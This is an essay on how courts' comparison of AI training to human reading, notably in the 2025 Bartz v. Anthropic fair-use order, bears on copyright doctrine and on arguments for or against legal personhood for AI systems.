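# The human-learning analogy in copyright and legal personhood for AI systems

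## Copyright, model training and legal persons

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled on a lawsuit that three authors had brought against Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude. Anthropic had copied their books to train large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. Alsup held that the training was lawful, but he refused to excuse the pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent library. He reasoned in part that the models had trained on the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different and not to replace the originals (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Fair Use*, 2025).

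The plaintiffs made the comparison first, arguing that training Claude's models on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that copyright let them forbid it. Alsup used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He answered that everyone reads and then writes, and that making people pay each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own work "would be unthinkable".

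The human-learning analogy compares training an AI model on works to a person reading and learning from them. Judge Alsup relied partly on this analogy in deciding what a company may do with books. But a human reader can also own what she writes, sign a contract to publish it, and sue anyone who copies it. If a court excuses training because a model resembles such a reader, does the resemblance also push the law toward treating the model as a legal person, with its own rights and the ability to defend them in court?

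### Training and the copies it requires

Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters by having it make predictions about large amounts of data. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report by the agency that advises Congress on copyright, starts from a small example. Suppose a company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. It might use the formula

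Sales = a × Advertising + b

where a and b are the parameters. They begin as a guess, say a = 2 and b = 5,000. A program compares the formula's predictions with past sales, takes the average squared error, and changes a and b to shrink it, arriving perhaps at a = 50 and b = 7,500. For an advertising budget of 100 the forecast moves from 5,200 to 12,500. The "learning" consists of that change in two numbers.

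A language model has billions of parameters, which engineers call weights, and they start out random. Software first cuts the training text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each one a number. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before:

P(next token | preceding tokens)

The training text supplies the correct next token. One of the Office's examples is a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the program checks how much probability the model gave to "people" and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this for each later token in the passage, and then for a vast number of other passages, some of which open with the same words and continue differently. To produce text, the finished system picks a probable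 next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

Training is meant to produce weights that capture general patterns and so work on text outside the training data, but sometimes the weights also hold particular passages. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose work the U.S. Copyright Office relies on on this point, explain that the patterns can be very abstract, very specific or anywhere between, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised text. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3 model with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical nonsense that nobody could predict from its meaning. Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent. It assigned each later word a probability above 90 percent.

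How common memorisation is remains disputed. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while OpenAI conceded that memorisation happens but called it rare and unintended. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that one model, GPT-J, had memorised at least one percent of its training set, which held more than 200 million documents.

Whatever the weights retain, a developer makes many copies on the way to them. Anthropic began by assembling its library, which included more than seven million pirated files and millions of print books that it bought, cut up and scanned. From there, as the *Order on Fair Use* recounts, each book that engineers selected for training went through further copying:

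- a working copy for the training set;
- a cleaned copy, without headers, footers and page numbers;
- a copy in the form of tokens, which the training process then copied again and again;
- a "compressed" copy inside the finished model, which the authors alleged and Alsup assumed to exist for the sake of argument.

Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made in all.

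Copyright law restricts copying, including the copying of works into training sets. The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare works derived from it, but does not give an exclusive right to read it. To establish infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work. Very brief copies may not count, because the statute requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that a buffer storing each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds did not meet this requirement. Training sets last far longer, and deleting them afterwards does not undo the infringement.

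A person can read a borrowed novel without permission because reading does not reproduce it. Training a model on the same novel requires copying it, so the developer needs either permission or a copyright exception. The human-learning analogy is an argument for granting that exception.

### Fair use

In the United States that excuse is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court has weighed four factors. Judges invented the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The factors are:

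1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves non-profit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. Google's image search is a standard example. Google copied photographs at reduced size to direct searchers to the full versions, a purpose the originals had not served. Alsup made his comparison with the aspiring writer under this factor, to help explain why he found training "quintessentially transformative". The comparison with human reading is less relevant to the remaining factors, which concern whether the work is creative or mainly factual,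 whether the copier took more than the purpose reasonably required, and whether the use costs the owner sales or licence fees.

The Supreme Court has called fair use an "equitable rule of reason", and courts apply it case by case. It is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise and prove it. When the evidence had gaps, Alsup therefore held them against Anthropic, which had resisted disclosing exactly which books it used for which models. The authors had sued Anthropic, which had to justify its own copying, and Claude was not a party to the case.

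### Legal persons

A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. This status, called legal personhood, can include few or many rights and duties.

Arguments about AI often confuse legal personhood with being human or having moral status. Being human is a biological fact. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. Legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties, depends on what legislatures and courts have decided. Most people accept that a dog's pain matters morally, yet a dog is not human and cannot own property. A corporation can own property even though it feels nothing. Enslaved people in the United States were human beings with as much moral status as anyone, but the law treated them as property. In 1857 the Supreme Court interpreted the Constitution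 as excluding all people of African descent from citizenship, whether enslaved or free.

*The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) draws on that history. Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, argues that American law has never tied personhood to cognitive ability: people have gained and lost rights according to their social position, and a human being of very low intelligence is as much a legal person as a genius. That seems right about who counts as a person, but it is less true of what a person may do, because courts consider mental capacity when they decide whether someone can make a will or run her own affairs.

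Legal persons can have different rights and duties, as a company and a child show. A company can sue, own property and make contracts in its own name. It owes taxes and can be convicted of a crime, but it cannot vote, marry or be imprisoned. A six-year-old girl is also a legal person. She can inherit a house, and if a careless driver injures her, the claim for damages belongs to her. But an adult has to conduct the lawsuit on her behalf, and she can usually withdraw from a contract she has signed. She cannot vote either, but she will be able to when she is older. The law also protects her body and her liberty in ways that would make no sense for a company.

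Legislatures have sometimes granted one legal right while withholding a closely related one. Forrest notes that some American states once let a married woman own property in her name but denied her control of it. Under an 1821 Maine statute, a husband's insanity, criminal conviction or chronic drunkenness allowed his wife to stay in charge of what she owned.

Whether an AI system could be a legal person is therefore several separate questions. A legislature could make the system liable for damage without giving it any rights, or let it hold money but leave every decision about the money to a human trustee. Standing, the entitlement to bring a particular claim in court, does not come automatically with other rights or duties. A similarity in how humans and AI systems learn does not settle which rights and duties either should have. Forrest's case for considering AI rights starts from the possibility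 that AI systems will become sentient. That is a claim about moral status, and a court can find training transformative without taking a view on it.

### How an analogy spreads in law

Here, "doctrinal pressure" means the influence that reasoning judges accept in one area of law can have on decisions in another, either through precedent or because people expect the law to be consistent. Its strength depends on how an idea spreads, so for the human-learning analogy, binding precedent, persuasive reasoning and public rhetoric need to be considered separately.

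Binding precedent is the strongest kind of legal authority and the narrowest, because a lower court must follow the appeals court above it, but only on the legal questions that court decided. The first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had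 used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

That holding binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California. Its reach is uncertain even where it binds. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, which produces new content, and that lawyers expect other courts to test the point almost immediately. A ruling by a single trial judge such as Alsup binds no other court. No court's fair-use holding can require a judge to decide that an AI system may own a patent or file a lawsuit, because those are different legal questions.

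Persuasive reasoning crosses such boundaries more easily, since a judge may borrow an argument from any court and is free to reject it. Alsup's treatment of the Ross case is an example. Only the trial court had ruled by then, and an appeal was pending. The plaintiffs cited the Delaware decision to support the view that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. Alsup observed that Ross's tool did not write anything new, and he preferred a 2014 New York decision that had found fair use on facts he thought closer to those of his own case. If the human-learning analogy ever influences a decision about AI personhood, it will most likely be because a judge or legislator finds it convincing.

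Public accounts of the ruling are not legally binding, and they change the judge's comparison. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, a technology blog's commentary, reports him as finding that training is "the equivalent of how humans learn", a much stronger claim than "like any reader". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an official case summary, describes a reader who "consumes and memorizes many books as inspiration". Anthropic's press statement, as printed by Law360, quotes the judge's sentence from "Anthropic's LLMs trained upon works" onward, omitting the opening clause about the aspiring writer. Opponents still refer to that clause. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, complains in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that the order offers little explanation of why training is transformative beyond that comparison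 and the purpose of generating new text.

There are three competing views on what the human-learning analogy means for AI personhood. The first is that the analogy leads toward personhood, because a legal system that excuses training on the ground that models learn as people do will find it hard to keep denying models any rights. The second is that AI systems remain tools, since the analogy only helps to decide what the people and companies who use them may do with other people's works. The third is that courts should stop using the analogy because it is false, as training differs from reading in ways that matter to copyright.

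## The argument that the analogy leads toward personhood

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor and filmmaker who advocates for artists in disputes over AI, fears that the human-learning analogy leads toward legal personhood for AI. Deseret News (2025) reports that in a July 2025 column for The Hollywood Reporter, he called training generative AI on people's work a "clear case of theft". He said Silicon Valley justifies this training by claiming that a language model is "no different from a person" who reads a book and takes inspiration from it. He has also warned that once people start saying an AI is "just like a person under the law", "we are asking for dystopia".

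The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* includes that warning. It also complains that talk of AI "learning" could lead copyright law to treat machines and their developers better than human beings. In the same article, Gordon-Levitt calls it "especially silly" to say that neural networks deserve "equal rights under the law".

"Equal rights" could mean that a company has the same freedom to learn from books as a human reader, or that the model has rights of its own. Gordon-Levitt describes the comparison as an excuse to "optimize business", which fits the company's freedom better. His warning about dystopia concerns the model's own status, and he does not explain how recognizing the company's freedom would lead a court to grant the model rights.

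### From reader to plaintiff

Four steps separate a judge's remark about reading from an AI system that sues, and each needs a premise that the earlier steps do not establish.

1. A model learns from books as a human reader does. For this to matter in law, the likeness has to cover whatever makes reading lawful, and the learner has to be the model, not the company that runs the training.
2. A reader who goes on to write is an author. For a model to qualify, producing new text must be enough for authorship, even if the producer is not human and meant nothing by it.
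3. An author owns rights in the work. This assumes that a model can own anything, and that the rights go to the model instead of its developer or user.
4. An owner of rights can sue people who infringe them. This assumes that a court would hear the model in its own name or let someone represent it.

Ownership alone would make the model a legal person. The lawsuit would only enforce what the model already owned.

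*DC Circuit Affirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*, a commentary on the blog The Illusion of More, links authorship to the ability to sue. It discusses a ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register an image with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. Had he won, the commentary warns, the system "could be named as a plaintiff in an infringement suit", and chaos would follow well beyond copyright. The commentary approves of the ruling on the grounds that non-humans cannot go to court over copyright and so should not be authors. Someone who welcomed AI lawsuits could accept the same link between authorship and suing and conclude that AI systems should be authors.

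People do not always own what they write. If a technical writer learns from years of reading manuals and then writes one for her employer, US law normally treats the employer as the author and owner. Taken literally, a comparison between a model and a human writer might therefore favour the company that runs the model. Thaler also made an argument of this kind, claiming the copyright because he owned the system, but The Illusion of More reports that the appeals court rejected it.

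The argument is stronger as an appeal to consistency than as a proof. As a proof, it fails if a court rejects any one premise, and American courts currently reject the premise that a non-human can be an author. But suppose a court excuses a developer's copying because the model draws on books as a writer does and produces something new. The model's apparent creativity would then have helped defeat human authors' claims. If someone later asked the same court who wrote the new text, it would have to answer that nobody did. A critic could fairly ask why courts give weight to the model's creativity only when that helps the developer.

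*Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of copyright developments, also treats the disputes over fair use in training and over AI authorship as early challenges to the assumption that only humans can create. Challenging that assumption creates problems for copyright law in both disputes, but it does not amount to an argument that an AI system should own anything.

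### Creative enough to transform, but not to own

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) ask how an AI system could be "author enough to transform material it has read" without being author enough to claim copyright. The question follows their discussion of Judge Alsup's order, which they call "startling" because he compared Claude's learning with a human author's. They regard the comparison as dicta, remarks that did not decide the case.

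Their parallel is a photograph that a monkey took of itself with a camera belonging to a man named Slater. The Wikimedia Foundation and the blog Techdirt argued that Slater had no copyright because the monkey took the picture, and that the monkey had none because animals cannot hold copyrights. On that view, the monkey's role as creator defeated a human's claim without giving the monkey one.

The three, two lawyers and a philosopher, are interested in such puzzles because they want the law to be coherent, meaning that its rules and decisions should make sense together and not contradict one another. They point out that legal philosophers who disagreed about nearly everything else, such as Ronald Dworkin and H. L. A. Hart, valued coherence. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. AI systems are objects wherever the law has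 settled the matter. This division comes under strain when an object does things that only subjects used to do, such as writing an essay or making a picture.

Alexander and colleagues would recognise an AI system as a person if doing so made the legal system as a whole more coherent, whether or not anyone had shown that the AI could suffer. Their argument is unusually relevant to the human-learning analogy because a judge who compares a model with a reader may well create an inconsistency in the law, even though he makes no finding about the model's feelings.

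They conclude, however, that copyright law can cope, mainly because "transformative use" covers two things. Sometimes a new work transforms an old one, as when the rap group 2 Live Crew turned Roy Orbison's "Pretty Woman" into a parody. In other cases the work stays the same and only its use changes. For example, a court let the legal publisher West put lawyers' briefs into its research database unchanged. The lawyers had written the briefs to help clients, and West's customers used them for research.

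Alsup cited the case about West's database of legal briefs, and he was judging the model itself, not the text it generates for customers. A company can put books to a new use without its software being the author of anything, just as West's database was not the author of the briefs. This greatly weakens the first step of the argument but does not defeat it, because the order also suggested, as Alexander and colleagues read it, that Claude's outputs might be transformative in the way a parody is.

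Courts may eventually have to rule on such outputs. Alexander and colleagues consider three policies, and each can be coherent if judges explain it properly.

- The law could deny AI outputs both fair use and copyright. Judges might then say that a creative transformation has to carry a message that a legal person intended. The cost is that this would in effect outlaw generative AI.
- The law could allow fair use but deny copyright. Judges would then ask only whether readers can find new expression or meaning in the text, whatever produced it. The cost is that free and slightly different substitutes could undercut human authors.
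- The law could allow copyright and give it to the people who make or use the system. The cost is that a flood of protected works might leave future writers with less room.

The tests for transformative use and copyright protection serve different purposes, so a text can pass the first and fail the second. Still, allowing fair use while denying copyright invites the charge of inconsistency most directly, because it can seem to treat a text as creative enough to be transformative but not creative enough to protect.

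A text can differ enough from its sources to be lawful and still have no author in the legal sense, because fair use concerns what someone has done with an earlier work and authorship concerns who made the new one.

Alexander and colleagues also think that making today's systems legal persons would make copyright law less coherent. The law can consistently refuse copyright to an object, but refusing it to a recognised person who can create "would seem capricious". If the law granted it, one company might launch hundreds of AI persons, each producing protected works faster than any human could. It would also be unclear who owned those works, for example whether each copy of a model owned what it wrote when a company ran copies on many servers. If engineers merged two models, it would be unclear whose contracts survived.

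They expect more serious trouble from future systems, in areas of law unrelated to training. People may want to leave money to a companion robot, have an assistant robot conduct business on their behalf, or marry a machine. An object cannot consent to a marriage. A robot spouse would have no legal rights toward the couple's adopted children and might be unable even to sign them up for a school activity. In such cases, people would want the AI system itself to have rights, so assigning those rights to a human instead would not satisfy them.

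For some of these hypothetical systems, they tentatively favour the kind of personhood that human beings have, which the law recognises and cannot simply withdraw. They contrast it with the personhood of a company, which the law creates for its own purposes and can dissolve. In their view, nobody can "upgrade" a company's status into a human being's, because the two rest on different foundations. If they are right, a court that let a corporate body hold copyrights on behalf of an AI system would not be taking a first step toward human rights for that system.

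### Analogies with companies and animals

In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) worries more about gradual change. Ehrett, a lawyer who once worked for the Republican senator Josh Hawley, opposes AI personhood but thinks some jurisdictions are on course to recognise legal rights for AI. He writes that law "proceeds and develops by analogy" and that two existing lines of American legal authority could support a plausible claim.

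A change in how lawyers think about rights underlies both. In his account, early Americans saw a right such as free speech as following from human nature, so the idea of a computer having one would have made no sense. Many lawyers now see rights as limits that a government chooses to place on itself. If rights are policy choices, nothing in the concept limits them to human beings.

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* gave business corporations broad free-speech rights, and an AI developer can argue that its system's output is the company's own speech. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, raised a free-speech defence after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued it in 2024. Its lawyers wrote that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". The judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's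 output was speech, but did not rule it out.

Ehrett calls this the most straightforward path to "de facto AI personhood". That phrase claims too much, because if the defence succeeded, Character.AI would hold the right and its chatbots still couldn't own property or sue. The company also argued that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Alexander and colleagues quote the commentator Clay Calvert, who thinks this argument lets the court avoid deciding who or what is speaking, but they doubt the court can avoid the question altogether. Scholars disagree about who the speaker is. Peter Salib, writing in the Washington University Law Review, cites Toni Massaro and Helen Norton for the view that nothing in existing law "rules out" free-speech rights for sufficiently complex AI systems, whereas Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the speech to the human programmers.

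The other line of authority concerns animals and would support giving rights to the AI system itself. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Its lawyers argued that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, pursue goals, communicate, understand that others have minds, and punish those who break the group's norms. Ehrett notes that large language models appear to have many of the same traits. He adds that AI rights would have far more money behind them than chimpanzee rights did.

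The human-learning analogy would fit easily into such a list, since a judge's statement that a model learns like a reader could serve as more evidence about the model's mind. But the chimpanzees lost because the court held that their cognitive abilities did not enable them to bear legal duties or answer for their actions. The court did not doubt their intelligence, so more evidence of learning would not have helped them.

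Advocates for an AI system would need to show how it could bear duties, and Ehrett doubts that anyone can. It is unclear whether withdrawing a model from service would count as a death penalty, or whether retraining it would count as rehabilitation. It is also unclear whether the responsible party would be the chatbot a customer talked to or the model underneath it.

An obvious objection is that babies have rights but no duties. Ehrett answers with law professor Richard Cupp's argument that personhood rests on "being part of the human community", where most members can accept duties, and not on each individual's intellect. If courts adopt that answer, no discovery about how models learn can make a model a person. Ehrett also thinks an intellectual test would be dangerous for human beings, because people with intellectual disabilities would seem to deserve less legal status.

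He expects further harm from AI personhood. Developers could escape liability for their products, and they would gain political power by speaking for the supposed interests of the AI "persons" on their servers. Legal recognition might also encourage people to replace human relationships with artificial ones. He argues that AI systems are tools, and that courts should reject personhood for them whether they compare the systems with companies or with chimpanzees. His argument does not rely on training on copyrighted works.

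### Forrest's argument from sentience

Katherine Forrest is much more open to AI rights than Ehrett, but her argument doesn't rely on copyright either. She defines sentience for an AI system as some combination of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, self-awareness, and an awareness of its place in the world. She accepts that people may never know for sure whether a system is sentient, and writes that in that case "the ethical tie" should go to the AI.

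She proposes the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment as the legal route. It forbids a state to deny equal protection of the laws to "any person within its jurisdiction". Courts already count corporations as persons for many purposes, so she sees nothing to stop them from including AI systems. The obstacles she sees are that the word "person" suggests a human being and that the present Supreme Court has shown little willingness to extend constitutional protection to new groups.

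Someone would also have to bring the case. People could put the AI system inside a limited liability company, which can sue, but any compensation would then go to the company, and the system would be merely one of its assets. Forrest writes that a more commonly used route would be for a court to appoint a guardian to represent the system, as courts do for young children.

Her essay lists the capacity to learn among the main traits by which human beings have set themselves apart from other creatures, and she says of judges and their staff, "Like AI, we learn from the world as it exists around us." A lawyer could argue that if the law privileges human beings partly because they learn, a ruling that models learn too would weaken that privilege.

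Forrest does not argue that the analogy leads toward personhood. A finding that a model learns would not meet her definition of sentience, which includes self-awareness. She regards the early disputes over copyright in AI-made images as questions of statutory wording, not of an AI system's legal status. She is troubled by the prospect of an AI system convincing a court that it can think and is unhappy with its treatment. A remark about aspiring writers in a copyright ruling would probably carry little weight by comparison.

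### Equal contributions without equal rights

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, go further than Alsup in treating human and machine work alike, but still give every right to people or the organisations that employ them. They consider systems that choose how to carry out a task. Suppose a user asks for a report on climate policy. The system reads the recent scholarship and shifts the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. The user likes the idea and asks for changes, and the system revises its approach again. After several rounds, nobody can reliably say which contributions came from the person and which from the machine.

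Copyright law normally depends on knowing which parts of a work a human being contributed. Mukherjee and Chang propose that when reasonable record-keeping cannot separate the human and AI contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent, a principle they call functional equivalence. In copyright, it would work as a presumption that the human being who directed the process, or the organisation that commissioned the work, is the author. To benefit, an applicant would have to identify that person, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human being had reviewed and approved the result.

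They would apply similar reasoning to patents, where the inventor would be the person who directed the research, checked the result and put it into practice, even if the crucial idea came from the AI system. This would require changing US law. For accidents, they would rely more on strict liability and no-fault compensation, so that victims would not have to trace the harm to a particular human decision.

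They anticipate the objection that this is a step toward giving rights to machines. They answer that the principle "does not grant rights to machines" and implies no moral equality between people and software. They compare the principle with corporate personhood, which let firms act in law without requiring anyone to believe that a firm is a moral agent like a human being.

The proposal shows that a legal system can accept a close likeness between human and machine creativity without letting the machine own anything. But it depends on a person being in charge. Clear evidence that an AI system had produced a work without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption, and the work would then have no human author to own it under the principle.

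## The argument that the AI system stays a tool

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal works only if a person is in charge of the AI system. In a lawsuit over training, the company that made the copies fills that role, and the second view of the human-learning analogy starts from that fact. Because the court is judging the developer's conduct, it can hold that training is lawful, and even say that a model learns, without giving the model any legal status.

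### The developer as defendant

Fair use excuses someone who would otherwise have infringed a copyright. A model is an object with no legal duties, so it has nothing to be excused from. The developer does have those duties, and as a corporation it was already a legal person before it trained anything. Judge Alsup's ruling that training was fair use relieved Anthropic of liability for the training, though not for its pirated library, and gave Claude no new legal capacity.

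When a machine makes a copy, American courts look for a person or company whose deliberate conduct caused the copying. Grimmelmann (2016) writes in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, "Employees can have volition; computers cannot." This rule sometimes protects the owner of a machine that other people use to copy, but it gives little protection to an AI developer whose engineers chose which books to copy.

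The first fair use factor fits the tool view because it examines the purpose of the developer's copying. Anthropic made the copies to build a system that writes new text, and on this view, Alsup's comparison with an aspiring writer is one way of explaining that purpose.

Suppose a bird trainer copies recordings of a song to teach a parrot to whistle it, and the song's owner sues her. She will tell the court that she made the copies so the parrot could learn the song. Whether or not the court accepts her explanation, nobody will read the judgment as a finding about the parrot's rights.

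Some prominent defenders of training hold both halves of this view. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that training generative AI on copyrighted works is usually fair use. He also said that GPT models have no thoughts, and no feelings they are trying to express, but that people who use AI as a tool may count as authors if the result reflects their own conception in enough detail (Sag, 2023). James Grimmelmann, another law professor, thinks courts have been right to excuse copying that only machines read. Yet in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, Grimmelmann (2016) argues that copyright law does not recognise programs as authors and should not. He allows that recognising them might make sense some day, but says that by then "copyright will be the least of our concerns".

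Who the defendant is determines who benefits from a ruling, but not the judge's reasons for it. The appeal to consistency is about those reasons, so the tool view is safest if courts can excuse training without relying on any resemblance between a model and a writer. Legal scholars have offered two theories that might let courts do this.

### Copying to reach unprotected ideas

In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) start from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, facts and methods in a work, which anyone may use. For example, the developer of a driverless car copies a photograph of a street because it shows a stop sign. The photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and composition, which are of no use to the car.

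An AI developer, unlike a reader, has to copy a whole book to reach the ideas in it. If that copy infringes, the copyright owner gains control over parts of the book that copyright law is meant to leave free.

Lemley and Casey therefore propose a presumption that the first fair use factor favours a developer who copies a work to reach and use its unprotected parts, even if the work is highly creative and the developer copies all of it. Harm to the market should outweigh this presumption only if the use directly interferes with the work's core market. The loss of licence fees that AI companies might have paid would not be enough.

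Lemley and Casey also make the practical argument that if developers needed permission, nobody could train on the works at all, so owners would not get paid. A training set can hold millions of works with thousands or millions of owners, many of them impossible to trace, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each registered work, whatever the owner lost. Their prediction now looks too strong, since some owners of large collections, such as Reddit, sell access to developers. But Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, argues that such deals cover only a tiny fraction of the data that the most advanced models need.

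Lemley and Casey compare machines with people several times in the article. Early on, they write that machine-learning systems approach problems "in much the same way humans do: by trying to learn", although they add that machines learn remarkably slowly and may need billions of examples. Near the end, they say that the law should not treat robots and humans differently, and that each should be "entitled to learn from a copyrighted work" in the way natural to it. Read literally, that sentence gives machines an entitlement, and an advocate of AI rights could quote it.

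Lemley and Casey's theory does not depend on that sentence, however. They explain that the copying is fair because its value to the copier comes from parts of the work that belong to the public, whether or not a machine is involved. Much of the article's last part applies the same reasoning to human copiers. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, an appeals court held in 1994 that an oil company's researchers had gone beyond fair use by photocopying scientific articles to keep for reference. Lemley and Casey think the copying could qualify as fair learning, since the researchers wanted the data and not the prose. They would also protect broadcasters who copy film of the Kennedy assassination to report what happened.

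The comparison serves largely to give people more freedom to copy. The article would recommend the same result in all these cases even if it left out the sentence about what robots are "entitled" to.

### Copying that no human reads

Sag reaches a similar result for most training with a different argument. In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, Sag (2009) used the term "nonexpressive use" for copying that does not communicate an author's original expression to the public, and argued that such copying should not generally count as infringement. Sag's plain-language version, in *Non-Expressive Use*, depends on whether any human ever reads the copy.

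Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, derives the principle from the rest of copyright law. Courts decide whether one work is too similar to another by asking how an ordinary observer would perceive them. They generally refuse to find infringement based on unpublished drafts. Sag infers that an owner's rights concern the communication of original expression to an audience. A copy that reaches no audience may break the letter of the law, but it does not threaten the interest the law protects.

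Several well-known decisions fit this account. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and its customers received almost none of that code. Later courts also excused a plagiarism checker's storage of students' essays and Google's scanning of millions of library books to make them searchable. Defendants lost when people could read or watch too much of the original. TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and made them searchable, went beyond fair use by letting its customers watch and share ten-minute clips. Fox News, which brought the case, did not dispute on appeal that copying for search alone was fair.

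The two theories lead to different conclusions in *Texaco*. The researchers copied the articles to read them, so Sag considers the use expressive, regardless of what they hoped to find. He cites the case as evidence that fair learning is hard to reconcile with court decisions.

Sag's theory of non-expressive use is close to the opposite of the human-learning analogy. The analogy excuses the developer's copying because the model resembles a reader, whereas Sag's theory excuses it because copying is harmless when nobody reads the copies. A court that adopted Sag's theory would undermine its own reasoning if it then called the model a reader.

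Sag compares a language model with a student. Asked to complete "the girl with the dark", most people would guess "hair", and they could not trace the guess to any one book, poem or advertisement. A model comes to favour "hair" after processing many texts, so Sag finds it more accurate to picture the model learning like a student than copying "like a scribe in a monastery". He calls the metaphor imperfect because the model does not understand grammar or society and, unlike a student, cannot ask questions.

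Sag uses the comparison with a student to explain the technical claim that a model's weights usually reflect patterns across many texts and do not store any one of them. If the claim is true of a particular model, the defence does not need the comparison. Nor does the comparison make the copying non-expressive when a model has memorised a book and can reproduce it.

### Why machine reading does not count

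Nearly a decade before Alsup's order, Grimmelmann wrote that these decisions had established "almost by accident" that reading by computers does not count as infringement.

The idea that copyright concerns a human audience is older than computers. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls in player pianos did not infringe the copyright in the music, partly because even an expert musician could not read them. Congress changed the law the next year because people could hear the music the rolls produced.

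Grimmelmann considers the modern decisions correct on their facts but finds the general rule unsettling. In the plagiarism case, the court noted that the company's employees did not read the stored essays. He objects that if checking for plagiarism is a good reason to copy, it should not matter whether a person or a program does the checking. The rule also favours less attentive readers, since a scholar who runs a program over a million books needs no permission, while one who wants to read a few of them closely has to pay for them. It encourages companies to use software for their reading and to copy more, and it would even protect spam programs that reuse Shakespeare to get past email filters.

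He then asks what would happen if robots regularly passed the Turing test by convincing people in written conversation that they were human. In copyright's traditional picture, reading is one person responding to another's expression, so a robot's status as a reader would depend on whether it had experiences of its own. Grimmelmann thinks nobody could ever find out. He suggests that behaviour might be enough for copyright, because the law can deter a robot from copying if it acts as though it cares about penalties, and encourage it to write if it acts as though it cares about rewards. Whether to treat it as a reader should then depend on how doing so would affect things people care about, such as public access to books.

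A robot that counted as a reader in this sense would gain a form of recognition, but it would also become answerable for its copying. Its developer would be worse off too, because training would deliver thousands of books to a new reader without permission, and the developer could no longer say that the copies had no audience. Grimmelmann does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his account. Excusing training as non-expressive use therefore gives companies a reason to resist the idea that their models are readers, let alone persons.

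### Exceptions in Japan and Singapore

Some countries permit training under statutes that do not mention human learning. Article 30-4 of Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970, as translated by Japanese Law Translation) lets people use a work, as far as necessary, when their purpose is not "to personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments it expresses. Its examples include data analysis, which covers extracting, comparing and classifying the language, sounds or images in a large number of works, and computer processing in which human senses never perceive the expression. The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

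Under Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, only a person's purpose and enjoyment matter. A developer can rely on the exception because the developer is analysing text, and anything the model gains from the books is irrelevant. If Japanese law recognised a model as a person capable of enjoying a novel, training that model might "cause another person to enjoy" the book and fall outside the exception.

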